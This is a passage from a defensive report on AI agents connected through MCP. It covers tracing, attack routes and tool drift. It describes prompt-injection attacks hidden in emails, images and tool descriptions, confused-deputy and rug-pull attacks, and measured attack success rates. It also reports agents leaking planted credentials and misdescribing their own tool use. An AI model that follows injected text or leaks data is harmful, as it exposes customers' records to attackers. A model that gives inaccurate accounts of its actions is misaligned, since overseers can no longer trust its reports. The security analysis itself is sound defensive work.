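### What a usable trace must record

A TraceElephant trace begins with the task, the name and design of the agent system, and the prompts and tools of each component. For every step, it records which component acted, everything that component received, what it produced and, for a tool call, the tool's name, inputs, result and status. What the component received matters most for finding the step that caused the failure. Without it, a developer can see that an agent accepted an order on credit but not which credit status the agent received.

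A deployment with many integrations needs a few more details:

- the server's original result as well as the version that reached the model, because an adapter may have dropped a field;
- the tool descriptions in force at the time, including any tools missing from the list;
- the time of each call, and any idempotency key sent with it;
- an identifier that other systems also record.

The shared identifier lets people follow one request through several systems. W3C Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines how to pass it along. When the clerk's request arrives, the host application creates a 32-character trace identifier and attaches it to each outgoing request in a header called traceparent, together with an identifier for the current operation. The MCP server records its work under the same trace identifier, notes which operation called it, and passes the header on with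 a new operation identifier. Anyone who has all the records can then search for the trace identifier and reconstruct the sequence of calls.

The header does not determine what each system records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software behaves, is developing common names for this data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists separate conventions for model calls, agent operations and MCP. According to TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, the MCP conventions cover both sides of a call and how the trace identifier passes between them.

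These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and the database company Greptime (2026) found no public date for a stable version as of May. According to Greptime's version history, version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the old name would miss records from newer software. The MCP conventions were added two versions later.

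### Where the record stops

A client's trace normally contains the request that went to a supplier and the answer that came back. The supplier's own records, if it kept any, cover what happened in between. The trace identifier helps find those records only if the supplier stores it and is willing to search for it. W3C Trace Context also allows a service at the edge of a secure network to discard the incoming identifier and start a new one. This protects the supplier from malformed or hostile values but breaks the link between the client's trace and the supplier's records.

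Suppliers have reasons to keep their records private, since the records may contain other customers' data or details of how the service works. Removing sensitive details before sharing can also remove evidence of what caused a failure. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts. The share of cases in which the method that reads the whole transcript at once identified the responsible agent fell from 54% to 4%. For two other methods, it fell to zero.

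Nian and colleagues propose giving each agent a secret key that slightly biases its choice of words, so that an auditor with the keys can identify which agent wrote each passage. This brought accuracy back to between 21% and 25%. The method requires every participating company to install the marking before a failure, and it identifies the author of a text rather than the cause of a fault in a database.

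### What tracing costs

A full trace copies whatever the agent handled, which for the wholesaler includes customers' names, addresses, complaints and unpaid balances. An attacker could then steal this data from the trace store as well, and the wholesaler has to control who can read the store and when to delete it. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using public tasks and a browser with no personal history, but they still filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers before inspecting each trace by hand.

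Traces can also capture secrets. If a developer records complete requests, the log may include access tokens, which anyone who can read the log can then use. Tokens and passwords should never enter the trace, because developers don't need their values to diagnose a failure. Customer and order numbers are harder to leave out, because if the software replaces them all with "[REDACTED]", a developer can't tell whether two calls concerned the same order. Replacing each number with a code computed from it and a secret key hides the number but still lets the developer match the calls.

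Storage costs depend on how the software saves the model's inputs. Suppose a task takes 156 steps, each step adds 500 tokens, and the model receives the whole history every time. The steps add 78,000 tokens of new text, but saving every input in full takes about 6 million. Saving each message once and referring back to it avoids most of the repetition. Some businesses save money by keeping complete traces only for tasks that report an error, but this discards the evidence from tasks that failed without reporting one.

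Automated analysis is cheap compared with human checking if the method is efficient. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens and the token counts Luo and colleagues report for DeepSeek, analysing 1,000 failed traces would cost about $22 with CoLFA and $950 with the step-by-step method. A person would need about 460 hours to check 1,000 failures at 27 minutes each, the rate for labelling Who&When. The tools can shorten this by suggesting where to look first, but their exact-step accuracy on long traces is near 22%, so about four in five of those answers would be wrong.

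### An order that ships twice

Suppose the wholesaler's customer orders 40 cases and receives 80. The clerk had asked the agent to send out order 4502 with the "release order" tool, which tells the warehouse to pack and ship. The table compares a full trace with an output-only log, which contains the model's replies and the tool calls it chose.

| Step | Output-only log | What the full trace adds |
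|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model calls "release order" for 4502 | The server returned the status "released" and shipment number 881, but the adapter passed on only the text "Request received" |
| 2 | The model calls "track shipment" | The carrier's server answered "No shipment found", using data that was 40 minutes old |
| 3 | The model calls "release order" again | The order system created shipment 882; neither release carried an idempotency key |
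| 4 | The model replies that the order is on its way | The clerk received no warning about a second shipment |

A developer who sees only the outputs would naturally suspect the model at step 3 and might add an instruction never to release an order twice. That could prevent another double shipment, but it would also stop the agent from retrying a release that had really failed.

In the full trace, the second call looks reasonable because the model had received a vague confirmation and then a report that no shipment existed. Under the rule in LongRCA, the likely cause is the lost status at step 1, the earliest unrepaired error. Under the rule in TraceElephant, the answer depends on whether the order system was supposed to reject duplicates. If it was, the decisive failure came at step 3, when the order system accepted the second release.

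A replay can test these explanations without shipping more drinks. The developer replaces the order integration with a stub, a small program that returns prepared answers and changes nothing in the real system. The developer takes the carrier's answer from the recording, because a live query would now find both shipments. They keep the model and its settings the same and run each version 20 times because the model's choices can vary.

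Suppose the model releases the order a second time in 17 of 20 runs when the stub returns "Request received", but in only one of 20 when it returns "Released, shipment 881". Only the order integration's response differs, so the lost status very likely prompted the second release. In another version, the stub keeps the vague text but refuses a repeated release. The model still tries again, but each run produces only one shipment. The developer therefore has good reason to repair the adapter and add duplicate protection. The replay does not show whether fresher tracking data would also have prevented the error.

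The stub also only imitates how the developer believes the order system behaves. If the real system sometimes turned one release into two shipments, the replay would not reveal it. The supplier's records could settle this by showing whether shipments 881 and 882 came from separate requests. The supplier could find those requests directly with a shared trace identifier; otherwise, its staff would have to match them by order number and time.

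## How does an added integration widen what an attacker can reach?

Each integration enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system or take something out. An attacker can exploit an integration through a stolen access token, text that the agent reads, a service that acts for the wrong person, or a compromised or badly configured MCP server. For example, the carrier's tracking data includes notes that drivers type. Order 4502 shipped twice by accident, but an attacker who can write such a note might deliberately cause the agent to release an order.

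### A stolen access token

Someone who steals an access token can use it without an employee's password and without going through the agent. Tokens can leak from logs, from the memory of a running program, or from a computer that an attacker already controls. The token's permission scope limits the damage. A token that can only read the calendar reveals scheduled events, such as van departures, while one that covers every file and database lets the thief take all of them.

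Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that broad tokens are also hard to cancel, because cancelling one stops every workflow that depends on it. The protocol's default can produce broad tokens, since the host application requests every permission on the server's list if the server doesn't indicate which ones a request needs. The documentation explains that a general-purpose application can't judge which permissions it needs, so the decision is left to the login service and the user at the consent screen.

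The number of credentials grows with the number of integrations. Changing order 4417 took two credentials, so twelve integrations built the same way would have 24. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can also steal the token and use it at the others. The specification that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July therefore requires each server to check that a token was meant for that server.

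### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

In a prompt injection, an agent mistakes text in an email, web page or other input for an instruction and follows it. The model receives both the clerk's request and the customer's email as text, and according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), language models cannot reliably distinguish real instructions from ones that an attacker has put in the data. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because anyone can email the wholesaler's orders address.

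An agent that follows such text uses its own valid tokens, so every access check succeeds. The agent can therefore open the customer database even though the sender of the email could not. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, calls this an "authorization bypass".

The amount of harm depends on what else the client has connected. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, processes untrusted content and can communicate externally. The table of the wholesaler's integrations has a column for each of these. The trifecta describes data theft, but an injected instruction can also do damage without sending anything out, for example by cancelling an order. The wholesaler's refunds go only to the card used for payment, so a stranger can't collect them, but a dishonest customer still can.

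### A service that acts for the wrong person

A confused deputy is a service that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. For example, the wholesaler's accounts server might connect to the accounting system with a single credential that can read every balance. A temporary warehouse worker with no access to the accounts asks the agent how much a local pub owes. The agent passes the question to the server, the accounting system accepts the server's credential, and the worker gets the answer. Because the server never checked who was asking, this happened without a stolen token or injected text.

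The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a version with an outside attacker. A proxy server connects many host applications to one outside service, and always uses the same ID with that service. When an employee approves access, the service records the approval for that ID. An attacker then registers an application with the proxy and gets the employee to click a link. The service finds the recorded approval and skips the consent screen, and the proxy gives the attacker's application access that the employee had meant for a different one.

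The proxy can prevent this by asking for separate consent for each application. The protocol's July version also deprecates the automatic registration that the attack uses, although Model Context Protocol notes that some proxy servers remain vulnerable.

### A compromised or badly configured MCP server

An attacker who controls an MCP server can use the server's credential to reach the system behind it without involving the agent. Some servers accept requests from anyone on the internet. *Exposed by Design* (2026) considers how an outsider with no login could list such a server's tools, run commands through inputs it fails to check, collect credentials from its responses, or reach other machines on the private network behind it.

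Servers that run on an employee's own computer typically have the same privileges as the host application, so a malicious one could read or delete the employee's files. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends restricting what local servers can access, and requires host applications with one-click setup to show the full command before running it.

An attacker who compromises a server can also attack through the agent, because the model reads the server's tool descriptions and results. The wholesaler's inventory server normally brings in no text from outsiders and sends nothing out, but an attacker who took it over could put instructions for the model in its results and read whatever the model included in a stock query.

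An integration's name is a poor guide to what it can do. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a text editor for agents whose folder-viewing tool inserts the folder's name into a system command, so a specially written name could run other commands on the computer. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that security-sensitive capabilities occur in many types of server, so a client can't find them by checking only the obvious developer tools.

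### Sixty possible routes

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email, which together let an attacker steal a file.

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of integrations. With n integrations there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the wholesaler's twelve make 66, and a thirteenth would add 12 more. Most of these pairs, such as the calendar and the inventory, are of little use to an attacker.

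It is more useful to count the routes by which data could be stolen. Each route needs an entry point that brings in outsiders' text, a store of customer records, and an outlet that carries data out. The wholesaler has four entry points, five stores and three outlets, which makes 4×5×3 = 60 possible routes. In one of them, text arrives in a driver's note, and the agent reads a customer's balance in the accounts and includes it in a web search, with every tool working as its developer intended.

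One integration can fill several roles. Email and support tickets each fill all three, so two of the 60 routes use only one integration. Another 23 use two, and 35 use three.

| Change to the wholesaler's deployment | Entry points × stores × outlets | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 5 × 3 | 60 |
| Add an integration that only holds customer records | 4 × 6 × 3 | 72 |
| Add a second mailbox | 5 × 6 × 4 | 120 |
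| An attacker takes over the inventory server | 5 × 5 × 4 | 100 |
| Remove the customer database | 4 × 4 × 3 | 48 |
| Stop email from reaching unapproved addresses | 4 × 5 × 2 | 40 |
| Remove web search | 3 × 5 × 2 | 30 |

One more integration can therefore add anywhere from zero to 60 new routes. Removing web search would eliminate more routes than removing the customer database, even though web search holds no customer records, because it is both an entry point and an outlet.

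These numbers count possible routes, so a deployment with 120 isn't necessarily twice as likely to lose data as one with 60. The same model reads the text on every route, and if it doesn't follow an injected instruction, the attack fails on every route that starts from that text. The count also leaves out harmful actions that need no outlet, such as changing an order. It is most useful for choosing controls, since closing a single outlet removes a third of the routes.

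### How many combinations work

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called SCAN-MCP to look for dangerous combinations of tools. The program extracts the code behind each tool on a server and uses a language model to judge whether one tool could pass something to another or make the other usable. It then links these tools into chains of up to four and sketches an attack for each plausible chain. It also looks for tools that are exploitable alone.

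The researchers ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports, 8,422 (31%) of which involved a chain. Most of these are unconfirmed. To measure accuracy, they drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, and tried to reproduce all 150 reports from those servers in isolated virtual machines.

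They confirmed 124 of the 150. The other 26 (17%) include some they couldn't test because a login or storage service was unavailable, so the share of false alarms may be lower. Of the 20 chains, they confirmed 19. None of those 19 attacks worked when they tried them with only the last tool in the chain, which is good evidence that the danger in these cases came from the combination of tools.

One such chain used a server that controls a web browser. Its tools could open a page, click on it and upload a file, and together they could send a private file from the user's computer to an attacker's website. The maintainers of a widely used browser server first judged the problem outside their security policy, but changed how the server handled uploads about two weeks later.

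Across the sample, SCAN-MCP checked 9,871 times, including repeats, whether one tool could feed or enable another, and found no link in 79% of those checks. The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine of the 100 servers. SCAN-MCP probably missed some real chains. A version with fewer filters led to 44 more confirmed problems, including eight chains, but two-thirds of its reports were unconfirmed.

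SCAN-MCP covers only part of the wholesaler's problem. It examines chains within one server, but most of the 60 routes cross from one server to another. It also assumes an attacker who can call the tools through ordinary prompts or requests, so the results don't show whether an agent would follow instructions in a stranger's email.

### Why the published rates differ so much

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara et al., 2026) reports a far higher rate. Automated scans of 222 Python repositories, each with more than 100 GitHub stars, found at least one weakness in 191 (86%). The scans produced 15,962 findings, and the most common type, at 30%, was missing authorization, where the code doesn't check whether the caller may perform an action. The paper gives no false-positive rate.

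The paper's "exploit chains" are types of weakness that occur in the same repository, not attack paths that anyone tested. For example, 87% of the repositories with a weakness in their tools also had one in the paper's "protocol" category. That category includes missing authorization, which alone appears in 81% of the repositories with findings (154 of 191), so the 87% overlap is weak evidence that the two kinds of weakness can be combined in an attack.

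Hou, Zhao and Wang's program, MCP-BiFlow, follows untrusted data through a server's code, both from a request to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, and from outside content to the result that the agent receives. It detected 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in a test. Across 15,452 repositories, it found 549 groups of suspicious paths. Reviewers confirmed 118 paths in 87 servers, and 111 of those paths could let an attacker run code.

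They rejected the other 431, 122 of them because the user's input didn't control where a request went. The researchers caution against using these figures to estimate the program's precision, because they designed it to miss little and then applied strict criteria for disclosure.

| Study | Servers examined | What counted as a problem | Servers with one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 | A scanner matched a known type of weakness | 86% | Not reported |
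| Zha and colleagues, chains only | 100 | A person reproduced the attack | 9% | 1 of 20 chain reports unconfirmed |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 | A reviewer confirmed an unsafe path | 0.6% | 431 of 549 candidates rejected |

A vendor could accurately quote either 86% or 0.6%. The rates differ largely because the researchers looked for different problems and required different levels of proof. The 9% is the best measure of working combinations, but it comes from only 100 servers, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 16%. None of these rates is the probability that a particular client will suffer an attack.

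### What agents do with the connections

Code scans can't show how an agent will behave. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) attacked working agents in three small test deployments, which handled email, confidential documents and cryptocurrency. They used four older OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. They counted an attack as successful only if the trace connected the attacker's input to a data leak or an unauthorised action.

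Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs. Instructions hidden in images worked most often, at 38.7%, followed by malicious servers at 34.5% and altered tool descriptions at 22.6%. Attacks that combined several tricks or steps succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those with a single entry point. A more complicated attack can fail at more points, which is another reason not to treat the 60 routes as equally likely. The main servers had deliberate security mistakes and the models are no longer current, so the 31.9% rate does not predict how often attacks would succeed against a well-built deployment.

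Data can also spread between integrations without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office and programming tasks that used eight trusted MCP servers. They planted fake passwords and keys in the files and databases, then checked whether the agents copied them elsewhere. The main measure covered tasks where the agent could have left the credentials out, such as writing a summary or a script. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still let them spread in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs.

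The path the data took affected the rate more than the choice of model did. With GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 0% on one type of path to 74.4% on another, and the problem was concentrated in tasks that copied data out of a web browser. A new integration can therefore weaken a client's security before any attack. If the wholesaler's agent copies a database password into a report in the file store, anyone who can read the file store can get into the database.

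### Controls on credentials

Acharya and Gupta compared 12 proposed defences with a list of 23 types of attack, and concluded that none covered more than 34% of the threats. They judged this from the defences' designs without running the attacks, so the percentage is approximate. The 91% they give for their own combined design is just as theoretical. Such limited coverage is still plausible, because most controls act on only one part of an attack route.

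Narrow permission scopes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token and what an agent can do when it follows injected text. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions and adding others when a task first needs them. This doesn't help when the task requires dangerous permissions, as when an agent that answers customers has to read their emails and send replies. A scope also tends to cover a type of action rather than a particular customer, so permission to read orders may allow the agent to read everyone's orders. The server still has to check whether the user may see each record, and the documentation lists skipping that check as a common mistake.

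If a stolen access token expires after an hour, the thief has at most an hour to use it. But host applications often also store a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a thief could steal and use to get new access tokens. Short token lifetimes don't protect against prompt injection, because the agent always has a current token.

Giving each agent its own account makes misuse easier to trace and stop. If three agents share one account, the order system's log can't show which of them changed an order, and a client that suspects one agent has to cut off all three. Separate accounts also let the client give each agent only the permissions it needs. But an agent can still misuse its own account, and separate accounts don't solve the warehouse worker's case, because the accounts server could identify the agent making the request but not the employee it was acting for. To solve that case,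 the server must also receive the employee's identity and check it.

### Controls on where data can go

A fixed list of recipients can keep an agent from messaging an attacker even after the agent has started to follow the attacker's instructions. In one of Hao and Tan's experiments, an image named a channel that the attacker controlled. The unprotected agent sent its message there in all five runs. With a protected server, the agent still read the image and sent a message in all five runs, but never to the attacker.

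Hao and Tan added lists of permitted values, checks on sensitive inputs and better logs, and removed instructions from the tool descriptions. These changes took 27 lines of code on average. The protections worked less consistently in the three full deployments.

| Deployment | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

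Hao and Tan list only 36 runs for each deployment, so the increase for documents may be chance. But their code scanner had found no remaining problems in any of the three deployments, so a clean scan does not prove that attacks will fail. A separate check of tool descriptions, inputs and safeguards caught all 12 real faults, but it also raised false alarms on nine of 12 clean cases.

A list of approved recipients also can't stop an attacker who is on it. The wholesaler has to email its customers, so a customer who hides instructions in an order might receive another customer's prices. Preventing that requires checking whose records the message contains as well as where it is going. Web search has no recipient to check, so it needs a separate control, such as limiting searches to product names from the catalogue.

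Using separate agents to read messages and send replies breaks this route. The first agent reads outsiders' messages but can't access stored records or send anything out. It passes on only fixed fields, such as an order number and a quantity, which a second agent uses to look up the order and reply. An attacker can still supply a false order number, but can't give the second agent instructions as long as the fields can't hold free text. This suits orders better than complaints, which rarely fit into a few fields. If the wholesaler passes on the full complaint, an attacker can again give the second agent instructions. Email and support tickets are also harder to separate because each brings in outsiders' messages, stores records and sends replies. The wholesaler would need one token limited to reading new messages and another limited to sending, and not every supplier offers both.

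Software can also track sensitive data and block it from leaving. In a small pilot with one model, Li and colleagues found that such a guard reduced the spread of the planted credentials. Instructions in the prompt also helped, at best cutting the rate to 0.3% while the agent still completed 80.5% of tasks usefully, but general reminders had little effect and results varied between models. A guard that looks for exact values can miss data that the agent has encoded or reworded. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists encoding as a way to avoid detection.

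Human approval can stop any of these attacks if the person recognises the attack, but this is difficult. As *MCP-38* points out, each operation in a chain looks legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals the theft. A clerk who approves a balance lookup and then a web search sees two routine requests. The approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and data instead of the agent's description of them. Hao and Tan ignored their agents' accounts when judging attacks, because these can leave out or misname the tools involved. People also tire of permission screens, so the wholesaler would do better to require approval only for refunds, new recipients and messages that contain customer records.

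## What happens when an integration changes after it was approved?

When the wholesaler approves an integration, it approves what the supplier offers on that day. Drift is any change the supplier makes to it after approval. The supplier can change the tools, their descriptions, the inputs they accept, the permission scopes or the server's address, all under the same name. It can also change the code behind a tool without changing the tool's visible definition.

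Drift is easy to introduce because host applications fetch the tool list again when they reconnect. Anthropic's connector documentation describes an MCP server as "a live API". A developer can add or change tools without resubmitting the connector, Anthropic does not schedule repeat reviews, and Claude picks up the new tools at the next connection. Bug fixes, mistakes and attacks can all reach clients quickly this way. In a rug pull, a server is harmless until people trust it and then becomes harmful. *MCP-38* includes a gradual version, made of small changes that would not individually raise an alarm.

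### One calendar update, two problems

The wholesaler's agent books delivery slots with a calendar tool called "create event", which accepts a title, a time and notes, and rejects any other field. The supplier then adds an optional "guests" field, and the calendar emails an invitation, including the notes, to every address in it. All the calls the agent made before the update still work.

The update can cause a fault even without an attacker. For example, the agent might start adding customers as guests, so that a pub landlord receives an invitation with a note meant for the driver: "two invoices unpaid, collect before unloading".

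It also creates a security risk, because someone who hides an instruction in an order email could get the agent to invite an outside address and paste another customer's records into the notes. The calendar is now a fourth outlet, so the number of possible routes for stealing data rises from 4×5×3 = 60 to 4×5×4 = 80, with no new integration. If the agent can also read guests' replies, the calendar becomes a fifth source of outsiders' text, and the total rises to 5×5×4 = 100. A list of approved email recipients wouldn't help, because the invitation goes out through the calendar.

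### What updates do to an agent's work

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) checked 1,869 remotely hosted MCP servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. It also compared successive versions of 515 servers published as packages. The latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

In a test of the effect on agents, an AI model updated 123 servers several times while preserving what the existing tools did. Agents attempted the same 201 tasks before and after the updates, and another model scored how well they completed each task from 1 to 10. After five rounds of updates, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools, merging them and rewriting their descriptions hurt performance the most, while removing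 tools had little effect.

In one task, an agent searched for train tickets by city and found every train. After an update to the tool's input description mentioned station codes, the agent looked up the codes, searched only one pair of stations and missed the other trains.

The benchmark's updates were artificial, but Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on older, real versions of 50 servers. GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on the old versions than on the current ones. This shows that the version matters, but it is not evidence that real updates usually make agents worse. If anything, it suggests that updates improve their performance.

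Software can catch many of these failures by checking each call against the tool's current definition. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed inputs, put outdated examples in descriptions and added similar-looking tools, then tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 500 tasks. The changes broke 67 tasks that the model had previously got right. In 65 of them, the model's call was visibly invalid or incomplete. Sending the model the specific errors and letting it correct them fixed 52 of the 67, while just repeating the request helped much less. But this check can't stop the calendar attack, because an invitation to an attacker's address is a valid call.

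### How often registered servers change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a census of the official public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers and scanned it for 31 patterns that suggest a security weakness.

Kraishan labelled 414 rows by hand to check the scanner's accuracy. Of 294 flagged findings, 165 (56%) were real. The other 120 rows were files with no findings, and two of those contained a problem the scanner had missed. Precision ranged from 93% for dependencies with no fixed version to 17% for command injection. The raw scan found a high-severity weakness in 11.1% of servers, or roughly 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. Only one person labelled the rows, so the study doesn't show whether others would agree.

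Kraishan then compared the successive registry entries of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| A silent change, where identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
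| Server address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Every rewritten description counts as silent drift, even if the rewrite only corrects a typo, and about nine in ten of the servers with silent drift had at least one rewrite. None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, so a supplier could replace every tool on a server without the change appearing in this table. The 40.6% therefore includes many trivial edits and leaves out the changes that matter most to an agent.

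Kraishan thinks most of the 370 host moves are routine migrations, which is plausible, since suppliers change hosting companies and move from free addresses to their own domains. The census can't confirm this because Kraishan did not contact any of the servers. A migration and a takeover look the same in the registry, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed a server when its host changes. At 4.2%, host moves are rare enough for a client to check each one with the supplier.

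Among the 6,699 multi-version servers with scanned code, those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. This correlation doesn't show which came first, because Kraishan scanned the code only once and compared the results with up to eleven months of changes. Kraishan suggests that careless development could produce both. Code size may also contribute, since larger projects give the scanner more to flag and may change more often, and the 2.96 isn't adjusted for size. Silent drift is a reason to look at a server more closely, but preventing it wouldn't fix a flaw such as accepting connections from anyone.

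The 51.1% figure overstates change across the registry because it excludes every server with only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed are 21% of the whole registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July, and found that 75.2% of servers never changed their entry. About 11.9% changed some part of their entry within 30 days, and 3.3% changed the description. The busiest 5% of servers made 61% of all the changes.

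This concentration makes daily rates misleading. On a typical day 1.465% of servers changed, which would compound to 35.8% over 30 days (1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30). That is three times the share Bharti measured, because many of the changes came from servers that had already changed.

Among servers that changed at all, the median first change came on the day of publication. Kraishan concludes that a typical installation review is out of date the same day, but this holds only for people who install a server the day it appears. Bharti found that servers change most in their first week and several times less often by their tenth week, so connecting a few weeks after publication avoids many of these changes.

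### Connectors in the ChatGPT and Claude directories

Registry entries contain little information about the tools themselves. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracks changes to the tools directly. PromptArmor sells monitoring for this kind of change, so it benefits if clients find the numbers alarming. From mid-May to the end of June, it recorded changes in 931 of 2,517 existing connectors, or 37%. The nine minutes in the title is the average time between changes across all connectors. That works out to one change per connector about every 16 days, though most connectors didn't change at all. If the wholesaler's twelve integrations were typical, four or five would have changed in those six weeks.

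| Change | Count | Does it give the agent new powers? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 | Often; OpenAI marked 196 of those in ChatGPT as destructive |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 | No, but it can change when the agent calls the tool |
| Tools with changed inputs | 664 | Sometimes, as with the calendar's guests |
| Connectors that began adding instructions for the model | 283 | No, but it can change what the agent does elsewhere |
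| New permission scopes | 86 | Usually |
| Connectors with a changed address | 50 | Depends on who runs the new address |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools that write | 21 | Yes |
| Tools reclassified from read-only to writing | 12 | Yes, unless the old label was wrong |

In the clearest escalation, 21 of 2,517 connectors (0.8%) went from read-only to being able to write. That count excludes connectors that could already write and gained more capabilities. Dropbox's connector, for example, went from 8 tools to 24. Its tools that can write rose from 3 to 10, tools marked destructive from none to 4, and permission scopes from none to 8. PromptArmor doesn't report how many of the 931 had only harmless edits, so the 37% measures how often a client would have something to review but doesn't show how often the client's risk grew.

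ChatGPT had only just added a field for instructions, which partly explains why 283 connectors had new ones. Some still deserve review, such as the Aleph connector's instructions, which directed agents to call a feedback tool whenever a result was wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data.

The directories also grew quickly between early May and the end of June:

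| Directory | Connectors | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,014 to 1,933 | 7,148 to 20,214 |
| Claude | 428 to 535 | 5,905 to 7,750 |

Together they gained almost 15,000 tools, compared with 1,686 added to connectors that were already live, so most of the growth came from new connectors. An administrator who wants to limit an agent's powers therefore has to watch which connectors staff switch on, as well as any changes suppliers make to existing ones.

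### Behaviour behind an unchanged definition

Comparing a tool's definitions can't reveal a change in what the tool does. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for such changes by repeatedly sending the same prepared requests to 59 read-only tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools returned different answers during that time, even though the servers' recorded versions stayed the same.

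Three of the seven tools report the weather, so their answers should change. A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation drifted further from its original answers until, by day 55, its answers had nothing in common with them, while two other tools on the same server stayed constant. The last three changed after a reinstallation. Their version numbers were the same, but the software allowed a range of versions for one of its libraries, and the wording of its error messages changed. None of this suggests malice, but it shows that a tool can behave differently under the same version number.

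ProbeID is also the name of a defence that records a trusted tool's answers to requests at approval, repeats some of those requests before later use, and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much. To test it, Chen and colleagues replaced four servers with copies that had identical definitions but sometimes returned wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The agent received a perfect success score on the benchmark either way, so a client that monitored only task completion would not have detected the wrong values.

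The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour. One looked up stored data by name, and the test requests used invented names, so the genuine and altered versions both returned a "not found" response. Each check also took about 500 calls. A simpler comparison, which checked whether the answers to at most 32 requests matched exactly, used about one-fifteenth as many calls and left eight tasks affected, but it works less well on tools whose answers vary naturally.

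A good test for the wholesaler would be to ask the carrier for the status of a parcel delivered last month, because that status should never change. Testing refunds would need a separate test account. None of these tests would detect a server that answers normally while copying the data to someone else.

### Freezing an approved integration

Pinning keeps an integration at an exact version. It suits servers that run on the client's own computers, provided the client pins their libraries too, but it delays security updates until somebody approves them. A client can't pin a server that the supplier hosts, because the supplier decides what runs there. The client can at least record the approved address and stop if it changes, as Kraishan recommends.

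A client can also store a hash of each tool definition, which is a short code computed from the definition's text that changes whenever the text does. The host application recomputes the hash at each connection and holds back any tool whose hash differs. This takes negligible computing power, but someone has to spend time reading the changes.

A connector's past changes are of limited help in judging how likely it is to change again, though PromptArmor suggests using them this way. When Bharti ranked servers by how often they had changed, rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Past changes did predict future ones, but only 5% of servers had ever changed their description, so the ranking could not distinguish between the rest. It also missed every new server. Bharti recommends hashing everything and adding a periodic full check, which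 is easy for a client with twelve integrations.

According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT already does this in business workspaces by keeping a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved for a custom MCP server. Later changes don't take effect until an administrator refreshes the list. New actions are then off by default, and ChatGPT shows the old and new versions of edited ones for comparison. With this safeguard, the calendar's "guests" field would not be used until someone had seen it.

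This protection can itself cause a fault, because calls based on the snapshot can fail if the supplier makes an incompatible change to a tool. The error doesn't prompt the user to request an update, and OpenAI doesn't alert administrators that the app needs a review, so a clerk would see the calendar stop working for no apparent reason.

For apps with configurable actions, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a standing rule that can enable all new actions, enable only those that read, or disable them. Even a new action that only reads can bring in outsiders' text or give access to another store of customer records. The rule also wouldn't cover the calendar update, which adds an input to an existing action. Anthropic lets Claude's administrators limit the damage by setting a tool to "Needs approval", so that a person can inspect what the changed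 tool is about to do.

### Asking again only when authority widens

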